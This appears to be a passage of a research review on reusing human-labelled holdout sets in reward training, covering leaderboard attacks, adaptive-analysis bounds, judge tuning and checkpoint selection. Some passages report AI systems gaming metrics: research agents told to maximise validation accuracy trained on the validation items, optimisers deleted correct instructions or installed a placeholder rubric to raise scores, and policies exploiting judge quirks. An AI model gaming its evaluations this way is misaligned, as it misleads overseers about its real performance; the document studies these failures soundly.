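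Blum and Hardt's version discards the judges that scored below 50% instead of reversing their answers. This halves the number of votes and lowers the expected score with 200 judges to 60%. They tested the attack on simulated labels, using 4,000 for the leaderboard and holding back 8,000. The leaderboard score became strongly biased, while the combined answers stayed close to 50% on the held-back labels.

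Rounding the scores is a weak defence. The attack still works if each reported score is within about 1/sqrt(n) of the exact one, where n is the number of items. For 1,000 items, that is about 3 percentage points. Kaggle, which hosted many of these competitions, rounded scores to five decimal places at the time, and Blum and Hardt point out that this is too fine to stop the attack on any set of up to ten billion labels.

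### An experiment on pure noise

A developer acting in good faith wouldn't submit random judges, but ordinary development can involve the same steps. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst who built a classifier using a common recipe. They generated 20,000 items, each with 10,000 random numerical features and a random label of +1 or −1, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new data.

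The analyst used 10,000 items for training and another 10,000 as a holdout set. They computed each feature's correlation with the label on both sets and kept the features whose two correlations had the same sign and were both at least one standard deviation from zero. To predict the label, they took the kept features with the strongest training correlations and summed them, each multiplied by the sign of its correlation.

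With 500 selected features, the classifier's accuracy was over 63% on both the training half and the holdout set, averaged over 100 repetitions. Its accuracy on a fresh set was 50%. About 500 of the 10,000 features pass both checks by chance alone. Chance correlations that exceed one standard deviation average 1.53 standard deviations, so the expected holdout accuracy of the majority vote is Φ(1.53 · sqrt(500/10,000)), or 63%.

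Checking each feature on the holdout set would have been good practice if the analyst had then scored the finished classifier on other data. Dwork and colleagues note that cross-validation would not have fixed the problem, because the analyst would still have used the same data for both steps.

A developer who writes a grading rubric for a judge can make the same mistake. Suppose the developer tests each of 40 worthless criteria on the same 500 labelled items and keeps the 20 that agree with people more than half the time. If the judge takes a majority vote of those 20, its expected score on those items is about 56%, although it would do no better than a coin toss on new items.

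### How the worst-case error grows

Theorists ask how wrong any of the k answers could be, whatever the analyst does. If the analyst fixes all the looks in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a single answer is off by more than ε to 2·exp(−2ε²n). The chance that at least one of k answers is off by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this to a small failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

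ε = sqrt(ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

The error therefore grows with sqrt(log k / n). The table compares this rate with the rates for adaptive looks. It omits constants and, in the last two rows, logarithmic factors.

| How the mechanism answers | Worst-case error after k looks | Growth from 100 looks to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averages, all looks fixed in advance | sqrt(log k / n) | 1.4 times |
| Plain averages, two or more rounds | sqrt(k / n) | 10 times |
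| Averages plus calibrated random noise | k^(1/4) / sqrt(n) | 3.2 times |
| Mechanism of November 2026 | sqrt(k)/n + 1/sqrt(n) | 1.8 times, if n = 10,000 |

*Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* sets out the first three rates, which come from earlier work. The rate for plain averages jumps at the second round and gets no worse with further rounds. The majority-vote attack shows that the jump is real, since its inflation also grows with sqrt(k/n).

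Noise helps because it hides the influence of any single item on an answer, so the analyst cannot build the next candidate around the quirks of particular items. It also makes each answer less accurate, and the k^(1/4) rate comes from balancing these two effects.

Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved the result in the last row in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* and checked the proof by computer. Apart from logarithmic factors, their mechanism can answer about n adaptive looks with roughly the accuracy that a plain average has for one. With that many looks, the guarantee for plain averages is too weak to be useful.

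### Splitting the set across rounds

Developers who know where their rounds begin can avoid most of the cost of adaptivity. Suppose a project has r rounds and divides its n items into r equal parts, using a new part for each round. The looks in any round depend on earlier parts but not on the current one, so they count as fixed in advance with respect to the n/r items that will answer them. Putting n/r in place of n in Hoeffding's bound, and still counting all k looks, gives

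ε = sqrt(r · ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

The number of looks appears inside a logarithm, but the number of rounds does not. The table gives the guaranteed error for 5,000 items with a failure probability of 5%.

| Total looks | Rounds | Items per round | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 1 | 5,000 | 3.0 points |
| 160 | 5 | 1,000 | 6.6 points |
| 10,000 | 5 | 1,000 | 8.0 points |
| 160 | 10 | 500 | 9.4 points |
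| 160 | 160 | 31 | 37 points |

Doubling the rounds from five to ten reduces accuracy more than increasing the looks from 160 to 10,000, so the number of adaptive rounds matters more than the number of looks, provided each round gets fresh labels. A team that writes 50 judge prompts before scoring any of them uses one round, but it uses 50 if it writes each prompt after seeing the last score. If every round reuses the same items and returns exact scores, batching doesn't guarantee this benefit, because the sqrt(k/n) rate applies from the second round onwards.

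These guarantees are also too weak for small sets. With 500 labels instead of 5,000, every error in the table is about three times larger, and the guarantee after five rounds would be only that the error stays within 21 points. The typical error is much smaller, because the guarantee has to hold for every look and every possible analyst.

The boundaries between rounds are often unknown in advance. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* gives an algorithm that does not require these boundaries and still achieves the same rate as splitting. The algorithm uses up its allowance only in rounds where adaptivity causes overfitting.

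The best method depends on how many rounds of queries build on earlier results. Liu, Qu and colleagues simulated an analysis with 400 queries in one batch and a final query built from the batch's results, and splitting the data gave the lowest error. In an analysis where each of 400 queries depended on the earlier results, the error was large for most queries without added noise, and adding Gaussian noise reduced it.

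### Limits on any mechanism

Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, proved that no computationally efficient mechanism with n items can accurately answer about n² adaptive queries from every possible analyst. An earlier result by Hardt and Ullman had put the limit at about n³. Known mechanisms that add noise can answer close to n² queries, so little room remains for improvement. The proof assumes, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

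The analyst in this proof works out which items are in the set. It gives every possible item a secret key and encrypts each query so that the mechanism can read the query's values only for the items it holds. Accurate answers then contain traces of those items. The analyst identifies the items from these traces with a fingerprinting code, a method devised to find which customers had leaked a film from the watermarks in the pirated copy. It then asks a query whose average over those items is far from its average over the population.

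This analyst is trying to make the mechanism fail and knows the population from the start, whereas a real developer labels data because the population is unknown. Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2023) objected to this advantage and removed it in *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model*. In their version, one party creates the population and draws the items, and a separate analyst, who receives no information from that party, asks the queries. The limit of about n² remains, although their proof needs the stronger assumption that public-key cryptography is possible. They also show that any efficient attack with the same structure as the known ones would need this assumption.

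For 500 items, n² is 250,000, far more than the 160 looks in the example project. Ignoring constants, a reward-training project is much more likely to run into the weakness of plain averages, which becomes serious as the number of looks approaches the number of items, than to reach n² looks.

The limits depend on the assumption, made in the hardness proofs, that a mechanism must work for every possible population. *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (Huh, 2026) shows that an efficient mechanism exists for populations that are dense relative to a known one, meaning that no item is more than a fixed number of times as likely in the unknown population as in the known one. The number of samples this mechanism needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries.

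The condition covers data whose features come from a known source and whose labels are unknown. Preference data meet it if developers can generate as many unlabelled prompts and response pairs as they like, because each of the two possible human verdicts is at most twice as likely as it would be under a coin toss. The mechanism would still need a large set, because its sample size grows with 1/ε⁴. An error of 5 percentage points in agreement is 0.1 on Huh's scale from −1 to 1, so that factor alone is 10,000.

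*Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether a mechanism needs outside randomness depends on the analyst's computing power. Any mechanism without randomness fails after roughly n·log n queries from an analyst with unlimited computing power, who can list every dataset that fits the answers so far and choose a query for which any accurate answer rules out a large share of the list. When the analyst's computing power is realistic, a mechanism can answer about n² queries without outside randomness by extracting a few random bits from the labelled items and stretching them with a pseudorandom generator. It must still perturb its answers, so the result does not apply to a script that returns exact averages.

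### What each kind of feedback reveals

The amount that the analyst learns also limits the error, whatever the mechanism does. Dwork and colleagues, in the paper with the noise experiment, count the possible feedback histories. If all the feedback in a project fits into b bits, there are at most 2^b different histories. Each history leads to one particular final candidate, which a patient person could have written down before anyone collected the labels. The bound for looks fixed in advance therefore applies, with 2^b candidates in place of k:

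ε = sqrt((b · ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n))

The argument requires the analyst to learn about the set only through this feedback. The table applies the formula to 50 looks at a set of 5,000 items, again with a failure probability of 5%.

| Feedback after each look | Bits over 50 looks | Guaranteed error of the final candidate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.9 points |
| Whether the candidate beat the best so far, with at most seven successes | 24 | 4.5 points |
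| Pass or fail against a fixed mark | 50 | 6.2 points |
| Score rounded to a whole percentage | 333 | 15 points |
| Exact score | 614 | 21 points |
| Exact scores for eight equal categories | 3,716 | No useful guarantee |
| Result on each individual item | 5,000 | No useful guarantee |

These are upper bounds on the error, and actual inflation is usually far below them. They still give a sensible ranking of the kinds of feedback, though the details depend on how the analyst uses each one.

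How much a pass or fail bit reveals depends on the threshold. The majority-vote attack needs only one bit per judge, whether it scored above 50%. About half of random judges do, so every answer is informative. If the mechanism reports only whether a judge beat the best score so far, the answer is nearly always no. Among 200 random judges, a new record occurs about six times on average, which leaves the attacker with about six useful judges. The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's leaderboard mechanism, relies on this.

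Exact scores can reveal every label in the set. Suppose an attacker scores a judge on all 5,000 items, then submits 5,000 copies of it, each with its choice reversed on a different item. Each reversal raises or lowers the score by 0.02 percentage points, and the direction shows which choice the human made. The attacker learns all the labels from 5,001 scores. Scores rounded to whole percentages hide these changes, but with 5,000 items they are still precise enough for the majority-vote attack.

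Scores for separate categories speed up the search because the attacker can reverse the judge's choice on one item in each category at the same time. With eight equal categories, 626 looks are enough. If the attacker gets a list of the items on which the judge and the human disagree, one look is enough, because each preference label has only two possible values.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, turned the counting argument into a rule for accepting changes. In their experiment, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a machine-learning program in each of 200 rounds. The model received detailed feedback from a separate development set, and the evaluation set was used only to decide which change, if any, to adopt. With three changes adopted before round 200, there are about 660 million possible adoption histories, or 29 bits. The rule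 divides its allowance for error among all of these histories, so each new change must pass a stricter test.

They compared this rule with one that adopted the best-scoring change whenever it beat the current version. Over 30 runs with 2,000 evaluation items, the simpler rule adopted 75 changes that did not improve the program on fresh data, almost a fifth of all its adoptions, while the stricter rule adopted none. Both ended with a real improvement of about 7 points. The simpler rule overstated the final gain by only 0.43 points, so the main problem with reuse in this setting was useless changes rather than a badly wrong score.

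### Reading failures and seeing a single number

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested how feedback affects agents that do machine-learning research. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus, tried to improve models on eight tasks. One task was to train a reward model on 160,000 human preference comparisons, with 5,000 more for validation. The agents could submit models for scoring on the validation set but could not see its items.

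The agents received a numerical score after each attempt and did not overfit on any task, even over runs of up to several hundred iterations. When Bertran and colleagues replaced the score with one bit showing whether the model had beaten the best so far, the final models did as well or slightly better on held-out data. The researchers suggest that the agents were mostly choosing between strategies that differed greatly in quality, so one bit was enough to tell them apart.

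They also checked how much information about the validation set the agents' strategies could contain. Another copy of the model compressed each strategy into a description of at most 32 tokens (words or word fragments). A fresh agent without access to the validation set then used the description to rebuild the model that the strategy had produced. In 38 of 41 cases, the rebuilt model came within 5% of the original's validation performance or exceeded it. A strategy that fits into so few tokens can hold little detail about particular items.

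The agents behaved very differently when they could read the validation items and were told to maximise validation accuracy by any means. They often trained on the items directly, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data. Access to individual items was not the only cause of this gap, because Bertran and colleagues also used smaller validation sets or added wrong labels for several tasks. The validation sets in the main experiments had at least 5,000 items, and the same agents might well overfit a set of a few hundred even if they saw only scores.

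Whether the feedback is a score or a list of failures matters especially for prompt optimisers, because they can copy what they read into the prompt. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that test cases, expected answers or detailed critiques can end up in the prompt almost word for word. A developer can find some of this copied text by reading the prompt, but nothing prevents the copying automatically. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), a prompt optimiser scored 95.3% when it was deliberately given the test examples as feedback, and 73.4% when they were withheld.

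The same thing could happen with a judge prompt. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 350 of 500 labelled items, and an optimiser reads the 150 disagreements. It adds 20 narrow instructions, such as preferring the shorter answer when a customer asks about refunds, and each one corrects three items. Agreement on the set rises from 70% to 82%. Some of the instructions may describe real preferences, but others describe one annotator's mood or a mistaken click, and these are as likely to hurt as to help on new items. If all 20 are like that, the judge's true agreement is still 70%.

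A person who sees only "70%" cannot write any of those instructions. A score on 500 items carries at most 9 bits, and the person probably uses fewer, for example to decide whether to keep the last change. A list of disagreements carries up to 500 bits, plus the text of the prompts and responses. The optimiser can also process a new list after each of hundreds of edits. A developer who reads every disagreement and patches the prompt by hand gets the same kind of information from the set, but more slowly.

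Reading failures is still one of the best ways to improve a judge, so the remedy is to read failures on items outside the selection set, as Hu and Tang did in their loops and TAG does when it tunes a judge. An instruction that merely fits an annotator's mistake on those items will then raise the score on the selection set only by luck.

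## Where reward training reuses the set: judges, checkpoints and hyperparameters

A reward-training project uses its human-labelled set mainly to decide how to build the judge or reward model, which checkpoint to keep, and which hyperparameters to train with. The table breaks down the looks and rounds in the example project, which scored 160 candidates on the same 500 items over five iterations.

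| Decision | What the developer scores | What the score decides | Looks | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge prompt | Each revision, against stored human verdicts | Whether to keep the revision, and what to change next | 50 | 50 |
| Reward model | Four models trained on different mixtures of data | Which one supplies the reward | 20 | 5 |
| Checkpoint and hyperparameters | Six checkpoints from each of three training runs | Which policy to keep, when to stop and which setting to reuse | 90 | 5 |

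Judge prompts account for less than a third of the looks at the holdout set but 50 of the 60 rounds, because the developer writes each revision after seeing the previous one's score. Reward models and checkpoints come in batches, and the developer can choose a whole batch before scoring any of it.

### Tuning the judge

Developers usually tune a judge by running it on the labelled items, reading the items where it disagrees with people, editing the rubric to correct those disagreements, and running it again to see whether agreement has risen. Each cycle adds a round of reuse and shows the developers individual labels.

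Automatic tools can test several edits in each round. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly adjusts a judge to human ratings as the conversations it grades change. In one of its methods, a stronger model reads a batch of rated conversation turns and writes 12 new rubrics. The program scores these and the current rubric on a different batch and keeps the best of the 13. It does this six times over a stream of 500 turns, so the six rounds involve 78 looks at the human ratings.

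The model that writes the rubrics reads each batch of ratings, and the next pass uses the same batch to choose between rubrics. No batch affects more than two passes, which limits reuse. But the current rubric has an advantage in each comparison, because the model that wrote it had access to the ratings that now decide whether to replace it. The early batches are also very small, with at most 20 rated turns for the second pass. PromptOps scores judges by their average error, but a calculation with agreement rates shows roughly how much a small batch can inflate the best judge's score. If 13 judges all had a true agreement rate of 70%, the best of them on 20 items would look about 17 percentage points better than it is, or less if their errors were correlated.

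Two other 2026 studies compared a tuned judge's agreement on its tuning items with its agreement on a wider or separate set.

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, asked language models to turn true, false or invented facts into sentences. A judge then rated from 1 to 5 how faithfully each text followed its input. To tune the judge, the researchers rated 540 texts themselves and repeatedly edited the judge's prompt so that its ratings would match theirs. They also rated 108 other texts, chosen in the same way, that they did not use for tuning.

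They measured agreement with quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

κ_w = 1 − D_observed / D_chance

D_observed is the average squared difference between the judge's score and the human score for the same text. D_chance is the same average after shuffling the judge's scores randomly among the texts. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the judge does no better than its shuffled scores. If D_observed is 0.9 and D_chance is 2.0, kappa is 1 − 0.9/2.0 = 0.55.

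The researchers used only one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, while tuning the prompt. They then gave the finished prompt to four other judges.

| Judge | Kappa, 540 tuning items | Kappa, 108 new items | Exact agreement, tuning | Exact agreement, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (low reasoning effort) | 0.776 | 0.755 | 67.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high effort) | 0.744 | 0.739 | 66.7% | 69.4% |
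| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 65.7% | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (low effort) | 0.700 | 0.750 | 65.4% | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 | 54.8% | 48.1% |

DeepSeek's kappa fell from 0.555 to 0.350, while Kimi's barely changed. Kochelka and colleagues read DeepSeek's fall as a sign of overfitting. The other judges are a useful comparison because they had no part in the tuning. All four matched the human score exactly more often on the new items, so those items were probably not harder. If the prompt had been fitted to the annotators' mistakes, the other judges would probably have scored better on the tuning items too. The prompt may instead have been fitted to DeepSeek's own errors on those items.

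The evidence comes from only one judge and 108 items. DeepSeek's exact agreement fell by 6.7 points, with a standard error of about 5 points, so chance alone could explain the drop. The larger fall in kappa and the contrast with the other judges make overfitting more likely. DeepSeek was also the weakest judge on the tuning items, so choosing a better model mattered more than tuning the prompt.

Kochelka and colleagues then used both samples to choose Kimi as their main judge, so the 108 items also became a selection set. This probably did little harm, because they had only five candidates and did not choose the one that agreed best with the human ratings. That was Claude Opus 5, which was too expensive to run on the full dataset.

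The second measurement shows a larger drop, but its cause is less clear. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Vansh Wahi describes tuning a judge that rates code quality from 1 to 5. On the 15 code directories used for tuning, the judge matched the human score exactly 80% of the time. On the full suite of 54, the same prompt matched the reference score on 28 (51.9%). If 12 of those matches came from the original 15, the judge matched only 16 of the other 39 (41%).

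Senior engineers scored only the 15 directories. A language model labelled the other 39, after Wahi tuned it to come within 0.3 points of the engineers' scores on average. The judge may have disagreed with this model on directories where it would have agreed with a person, so the drop may reflect the change of labeller as well as overfitting. With only 15 items, the 80% also has a wide 95% interval, from about 55% to 93%.

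Wahi also reports results for six successive versions of the judge on the 54 directories. The first five matched 25, 24, 25, 24 and 23 reference scores. Four of these versions changed the rubric's content, such as by adding stricter definitions and limiting the score for known defects, and none beat the original. The sixth required the judge to write its reasons before its score and matched 28.

Wahi credits the new order, and the judge's average error did fall from 0.72 to 0.57 points. But with 54 items, the standard error of one agreement rate is about 7 points. The best of six equally good versions would beat their average by about 8.6 points if their errors were independent, or by 3.8 points if the correlation were 0.8. The sixth version beat the average of all six by 5.9 points, so luck could account for much of its lead.

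### Choosing a checkpoint and deciding when to stop

Collecting new human ratings for every checkpoint removes part of the problem, because annotators make different mistakes each time. But the prompts stay the same, so a checkpoint that happens to suit them will keep its advantage.

Developers need to evaluate a policy many times during training because they cannot tell from the reward when to stop. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and the reward rose throughout the run. They then used GPT-4o in place of human raters to compare checkpoints in pairs, and converted the results into Elo ratings, a scale on which the gap between two checkpoints predicts how often each wins. The policy's rating was 1178 at the start, 1182 after 79 training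 steps and 1164 after 158.

Both changes are small, although the paper calls the later fall severe. The step-79 checkpoint won about 51% of its comparisons with the starting model and about 53% with the step-158 checkpoint. A developer would need roughly 1,500 comparisons to distinguish a 52.6% win rate from 50% by two standard errors. Evaluating only two checkpoints also leaves the best stopping point unknown, since the peak could lie anywhere in the run. Evaluating more checkpoints would narrow the range, but each evaluation would be just as noisy.

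Limiting the reward does not remove the need for labels. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues used a larger reward model to supply the true score and tested a method that holds the reward near a chosen level. They chose this level by running the training several times and noting where the true score began to fall. The method kept the reward close to that level, but the true score kept changing.

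A developer who scores 20 saved checkpoints after a run ends looks at the holdout set 20 times, but in only one round. Another round begins when the developer uses a score to change the training, for example by adjusting a setting halfway through a run or starting the next run from the best checkpoint.

Noisy scores can also lead a developer to stop a run too early. Suppose a policy's true agreement is near 70% and improves by 0.5 points between evaluations. If the developer scores it on 500 items and successive scores have a correlation of 0.8, the measured change has a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so the score falls about 35% of the time even though the policy is improving. A rule that stops at the first fall would probably end the run within three comparisons.

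Chang and colleagues found that almost all the apparent benefit of picking the best checkpoint in supervised fine-tuning was luck. They also tested whether a larger labelled set helps, using the same training runs and test questions and varying only the number of validation items used to choose a checkpoint. The table compares the chosen checkpoint's accuracy on separate test questions with that of the last checkpoint. The figures for 32 items are calculated from the reported gains.

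| Experiment | Validation items | Chosen minus last checkpoint, 32 items | Chosen minus last checkpoint, all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 60 runs | 32 or about 310 | −0.31 points | +0.01 points |
| Commonsense questions, 12 runs | 32 or 1,024 | −0.78 points | +0.09 points |
| School mathematics, 12 runs | 32 or 1,024 | −0.05 points | +0.35 points |

More items led to better choices in all three experiments, with gains of 0.3 to 0.9 points. But even with the full set, the chosen checkpoint was not clearly better than the last one, because every 95% interval for the difference included zero. With 32 items, choosing the top-scoring checkpoint did worse on average than keeping the last one.

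Chang and colleagues also tested a method that uses no labels. It finds the most common answer to each question across all the checkpoints, then picks the checkpoint that gives those answers most often. On the mathematics runs it beat the last checkpoint by 0.15 points, a difference that is again within the range of chance. A developer could use it to save human labels for other decisions, but it needs answers that a program can compare, so it does not suit essays or conversations.

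In reinforcement learning, the last checkpoint can be a much worse choice. Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *RECURSE*, trained a judge that decides whether a response meets each item on a list of criteria. Its reward came from a second copy of the same model, called the checker, which scored the judge's reasoning from 0 to 4. Human labels had no part in the reward. The researchers used them only to decide when to stop, with 100 prompts covering about 250 criteria whose verdicts people had checked. They scored the model on these every ten steps for 200 steps, using the index

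V = (A + 2(1 − e)) / 3

Here A is the share of criteria the judge got right, and e is the checker's average error as a fraction of its scale. The error counts double because training depends on the difference between two of the checker's scores, and both can be wrong.

For a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, V peaked at step 130. The judge's accuracy on the 100 prompts kept rising, from 73.7% at step 130 to 75.9% at step 200, so a developer who used accuracy alone would have chosen step 180. The step-180 checkpoint beat the untrained judge on only two of four outside benchmarks, while the step-130 checkpoint beat it on all four. On average, the step-130 checkpoint scored 1.2 points below the best checkpoint for each benchmark, compared with 5.4 points for step 180. For the smaller Gemma model, selecting by V or by accuracy gave the same step.

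Adaptive reuse probably does not explain why accuracy was a poor guide here, because no human label entered the reward. The set's prompts resembled the training prompts, so the judge could keep improving on them while it got worse on other kinds of task. Accuracy would probably have risen in the same way on a fresh set of the same type.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the choice of checkpoint depended on which validation prompts they used. They split the 100 prompts into three parts and chose a checkpoint three times, leaving out a different part each time. The chosen steps were 140, 130 and 130 for Qwen, and 160, 170 and 160 for Gemma, so the choices for each model differed by at most one saved checkpoint.

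The result suggests that V had a real peak in these runs, but the test is weak because any two of the three subsets shared about half their prompts and all three choices came from the same training run. The test also does not measure inflation, since a stable choice can still have a score that is too high. At step 130, V was 0.742, with a 95% interval of 0.685 to 0.797 that does not account for picking the highest of 20 values. The researchers acknowledge the problem and suggest formal stopping rules as future work. They argue that the exact step matters little because checkpoints within the peak region performed about equally well elsewhere.

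### Reusing hyperparameters

Each hyperparameter multiplies the number of looks because every value needs its own training run. Testing three learning rates takes three runs. Testing each with three strengths of the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point takes nine, and doing this for two reward models takes 18. With six checkpoints per run, one iteration takes 108 looks.

A developer who fixes all 18 combinations in advance uses one round. Automatic search tools often use many more because they choose the next combination based on earlier results. One such tool, the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, models which configurations have done well and which badly, then proposes one that resembles the successful group. Kleinkop and colleagues use it to choose examples for a judge's prompt. Searching the 18 combinations with it one run at a time could take up to 18 rounds.

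Many of these comparisons are between settings that make little difference. Dai and colleagues tried four values for one setting in their training method, and the true score followed a similar curve each time, so any one value's lead would be mostly luck.

That luck can persist when the developer carries the winning setting into the next iteration. Suppose a project makes ten choices over five iterations, each between two equally good settings. The developer compares each pair on the same 500 items, where both settings score about 70% and their item scores have a correlation of 0.8. On average, the winner of each comparison then looks about 0.5 points better than it is. If a setting pushes every new policy towards the same lucky answers, and the effects of different settings add, the ten small advantages accumulate as in the majority-vote attack and inflate the final score by about 5 points.

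The real effect is probably smaller than 5 points. Some of the luck comes from random variation in a single training run and disappears in the next run. The rest remains until the developer compares the settings on new items, because the old items favour the same setting each time. This is a calculation under simple assumptions, and neither Dai and colleagues nor Kleinkop and colleagues tested it.

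Some projects avoid the problem by using separate data for each purpose. Kleinkop and colleagues set their optimisers' parameters on 49 conversation turns that they did not use in the main experiments. The set is small, but overfitting to it could not inflate the results reported on other data.

Other projects use one large set that a judge scores. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026), mentioned earlier for tracking the judge's reward on unseen prompts, set aside 15% of roughly 100,000 questions for both model selection and hyperparameter tuning. With about 15,000 questions, the standard error of an average score is less than 0.4 points, so even a long search would inflate scores only slightly. But because the scores come from the judge, even a set this large cannot replace human labels as a check on the judge.

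### When the chosen judge becomes the reward

A checkpoint that scores well on the holdout set by chance is usually no worse than its rivals, but its score is too high. A judge that scores well by chance can do more damage because the policy then trains against it. How the damage happens depends on how the developer arrived at the judge.

If a developer writes several judges in advance and chooses the one with the highest score, luck may inflate that score, but it doesn't make the judge worse. The harm comes from relying on the inflated score. A developer who believes the judge agrees with people 78% of the time, when the real figure is 74%, may train the policy for longer or weaken the penalty that restrains it.

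The harm is more direct if the developer edited the judge after reading the labels, because the rubric may then contain rules that reflect mistakes in the set. Suppose that in 10 of the 500 labelled pairs, one response ends by offering more help, and people happened to choose it in most of them for unrelated reasons. The developer then adds a rule that favours such endings. On responses like those in the set, the rule matters in only 2% of comparisons, so it can lower the judge's true agreement by at most 2 percentage points.

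Reinforcement learning makes the rule matter more often. Adding an offer of help is easy and earns a higher reward, so the policy learns to do it in every response, even though the judge's preference for such offers barely affected its accuracy. The 500 stored pairs cannot reveal this change, because they contain old responses and the rule came from their labels.

This argument has weak points. Many rules that fit noise are narrow, such as one about refund requests, so a policy gains little from exploiting them. A judge's general biases, such as a preference for longer answers, may matter more, and they exist without any tuning. The argument is strongest for a rule that rests on a few labels but could apply to almost any response. Such rules are most likely when the set is small.

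Dai and colleagues introduced errors into 15% of the labels used to train a 1.1-billion-parameter reward model, then trained policies against it. For every training method they tested, the true score was lower than in the experiments without these errors. This shows that label errors can affect the policy through the reward. However, the errors were in training labels and did not come from repeated selection on a small set. A larger reward model also stood in for people.

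Wahi describes a label error that reached an agent through prompt optimisation rather than reinforcement learning. A program that converted reviewers' feedback into labels had marked some faulty contract clauses as acceptable. One agreement lacked compulsory tax clauses, and the agent correctly reported the omission. Because the label was wrong, the evaluation counted this as a mistake, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. The agent's score rose while its work got worse.

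In another of Wahi's cases, an optimiser replaced a judge's entire rubric with placeholder text. The judge stopped giving usable ratings, so the evaluation program recorded a default score of 3 for everything. Because the human ratings averaged close to 3, the judge's measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the program selected the broken judge. Only a human review caught the mistake. Used as a reward, this judge would have given the policy nothing to learn from, because every response would have received the same score.

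Kochelka and colleagues give a reason to check a judge's errors as well as its overall agreement with people. On the 1-to-5 scale, DeepSeek rated texts based on false facts 0.177 points lower than texts based on true ones, a bias that its agreement score on the tuning items did not reveal. For Kimi, which agreed better with people, the difference was only 0.049 points. If a developer used a judge with DeepSeek's bias as a reward, the policy might learn to avoid statements that seem implausible, even where the instructions call for them. The researchers did not test this.

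Liu and colleagues also found evidence that careful selection can help. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model on preference pairs labelled by their chosen judge and, separately, on pairs labelled by the untuned version of that judge. On a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 80.9% before training, 79.0% after training on the untuned judge's labels and 81.5% after training on the chosen judge's. The chosen judge's labels also gave better results on two other benchmarks. In this case, a set of 100 prompts was therefore enough to find a useful judge, even after 20 looks.

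None of these studies tested the argument directly by comparing a policy trained on a judge chosen with a heavily reused set to one trained on a judge chosen with fresh labels. Nor did any of them measure how much less reliable a human-labelled set becomes over successive iterations of real human feedback. Wolf and colleagues ran four iterations, but they used simulated labels, which made reuse unnecessary.

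## How much overfitting reused public test sets have shown

Public machine-learning benchmarks have been reused for much longer than any reward-training project's holdout set. Researchers have scored thousands of models on the same few test sets, usually with exact scores and no protection against overfitting, so in the worst case those scores could be badly wrong. Since 2019, several groups have checked and found much less overfitting than the worst-case theory allows.

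### Kaggle's public and private leaderboards

On Kaggle, teams compete to predict hidden labels. The site randomly splits the test items into a public part and a private part, without revealing which items are in which. Teams submit predictions for every item but see only their public scores until the competition ends, when the private scores are revealed and decide the winner. The public part therefore works as a reused selection set, and the private part as an audit set used once.

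In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) used this design to estimate inflation in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They subtracted each submission's private score from its public score. In the four largest of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the two scores stayed close, and submissions that improved on the public items also improved on the private ones. Even among the top 10% of submissions by public score, the gap was at most about one percentage point.

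One of the four, a speech-recognition challenge, had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public items, yet its top submissions did slightly better on the private items than on the public ones. With 24,263 submissions against 3,171 coin-toss preference labels, the majority-vote attack would score about 99% on those labels.

Roelofs and colleagues found signs of mild overfitting when they tested each gap between public and private scores against chance. Gaps too large for a random split were most common among the top 10% of submissions and least common among teams' first submissions, which were made before any feedback. Adaptive reuse would produce this pattern, but the winner's curse would also produce part of it, because a high public score is partly luck. The test also treats similar submissions as independent, and it flags even tiny gaps when a test set has hundreds of thousands of items.

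In most of the 34 accuracy competitions, the average gap was between −2 and +2 points, and the gaps centred on zero. Five competitions had larger gaps. In the worst case, the organisers had not split the data at random. Another had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Of the other three, one had a public set of 90 items and two had private sets of 100 and 209. The gaps were smaller among the very best submissions, so Roelofs and colleagues did not count these competitions as cases of adaptive overfitting.

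Those outliers have test sets about the size of the human-labelled sets used in reward training. Their scores are too noisy to show whether reuse did harm, so the study offers reassurance about sets of several thousand items but little evidence about sets of a few hundred. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting.

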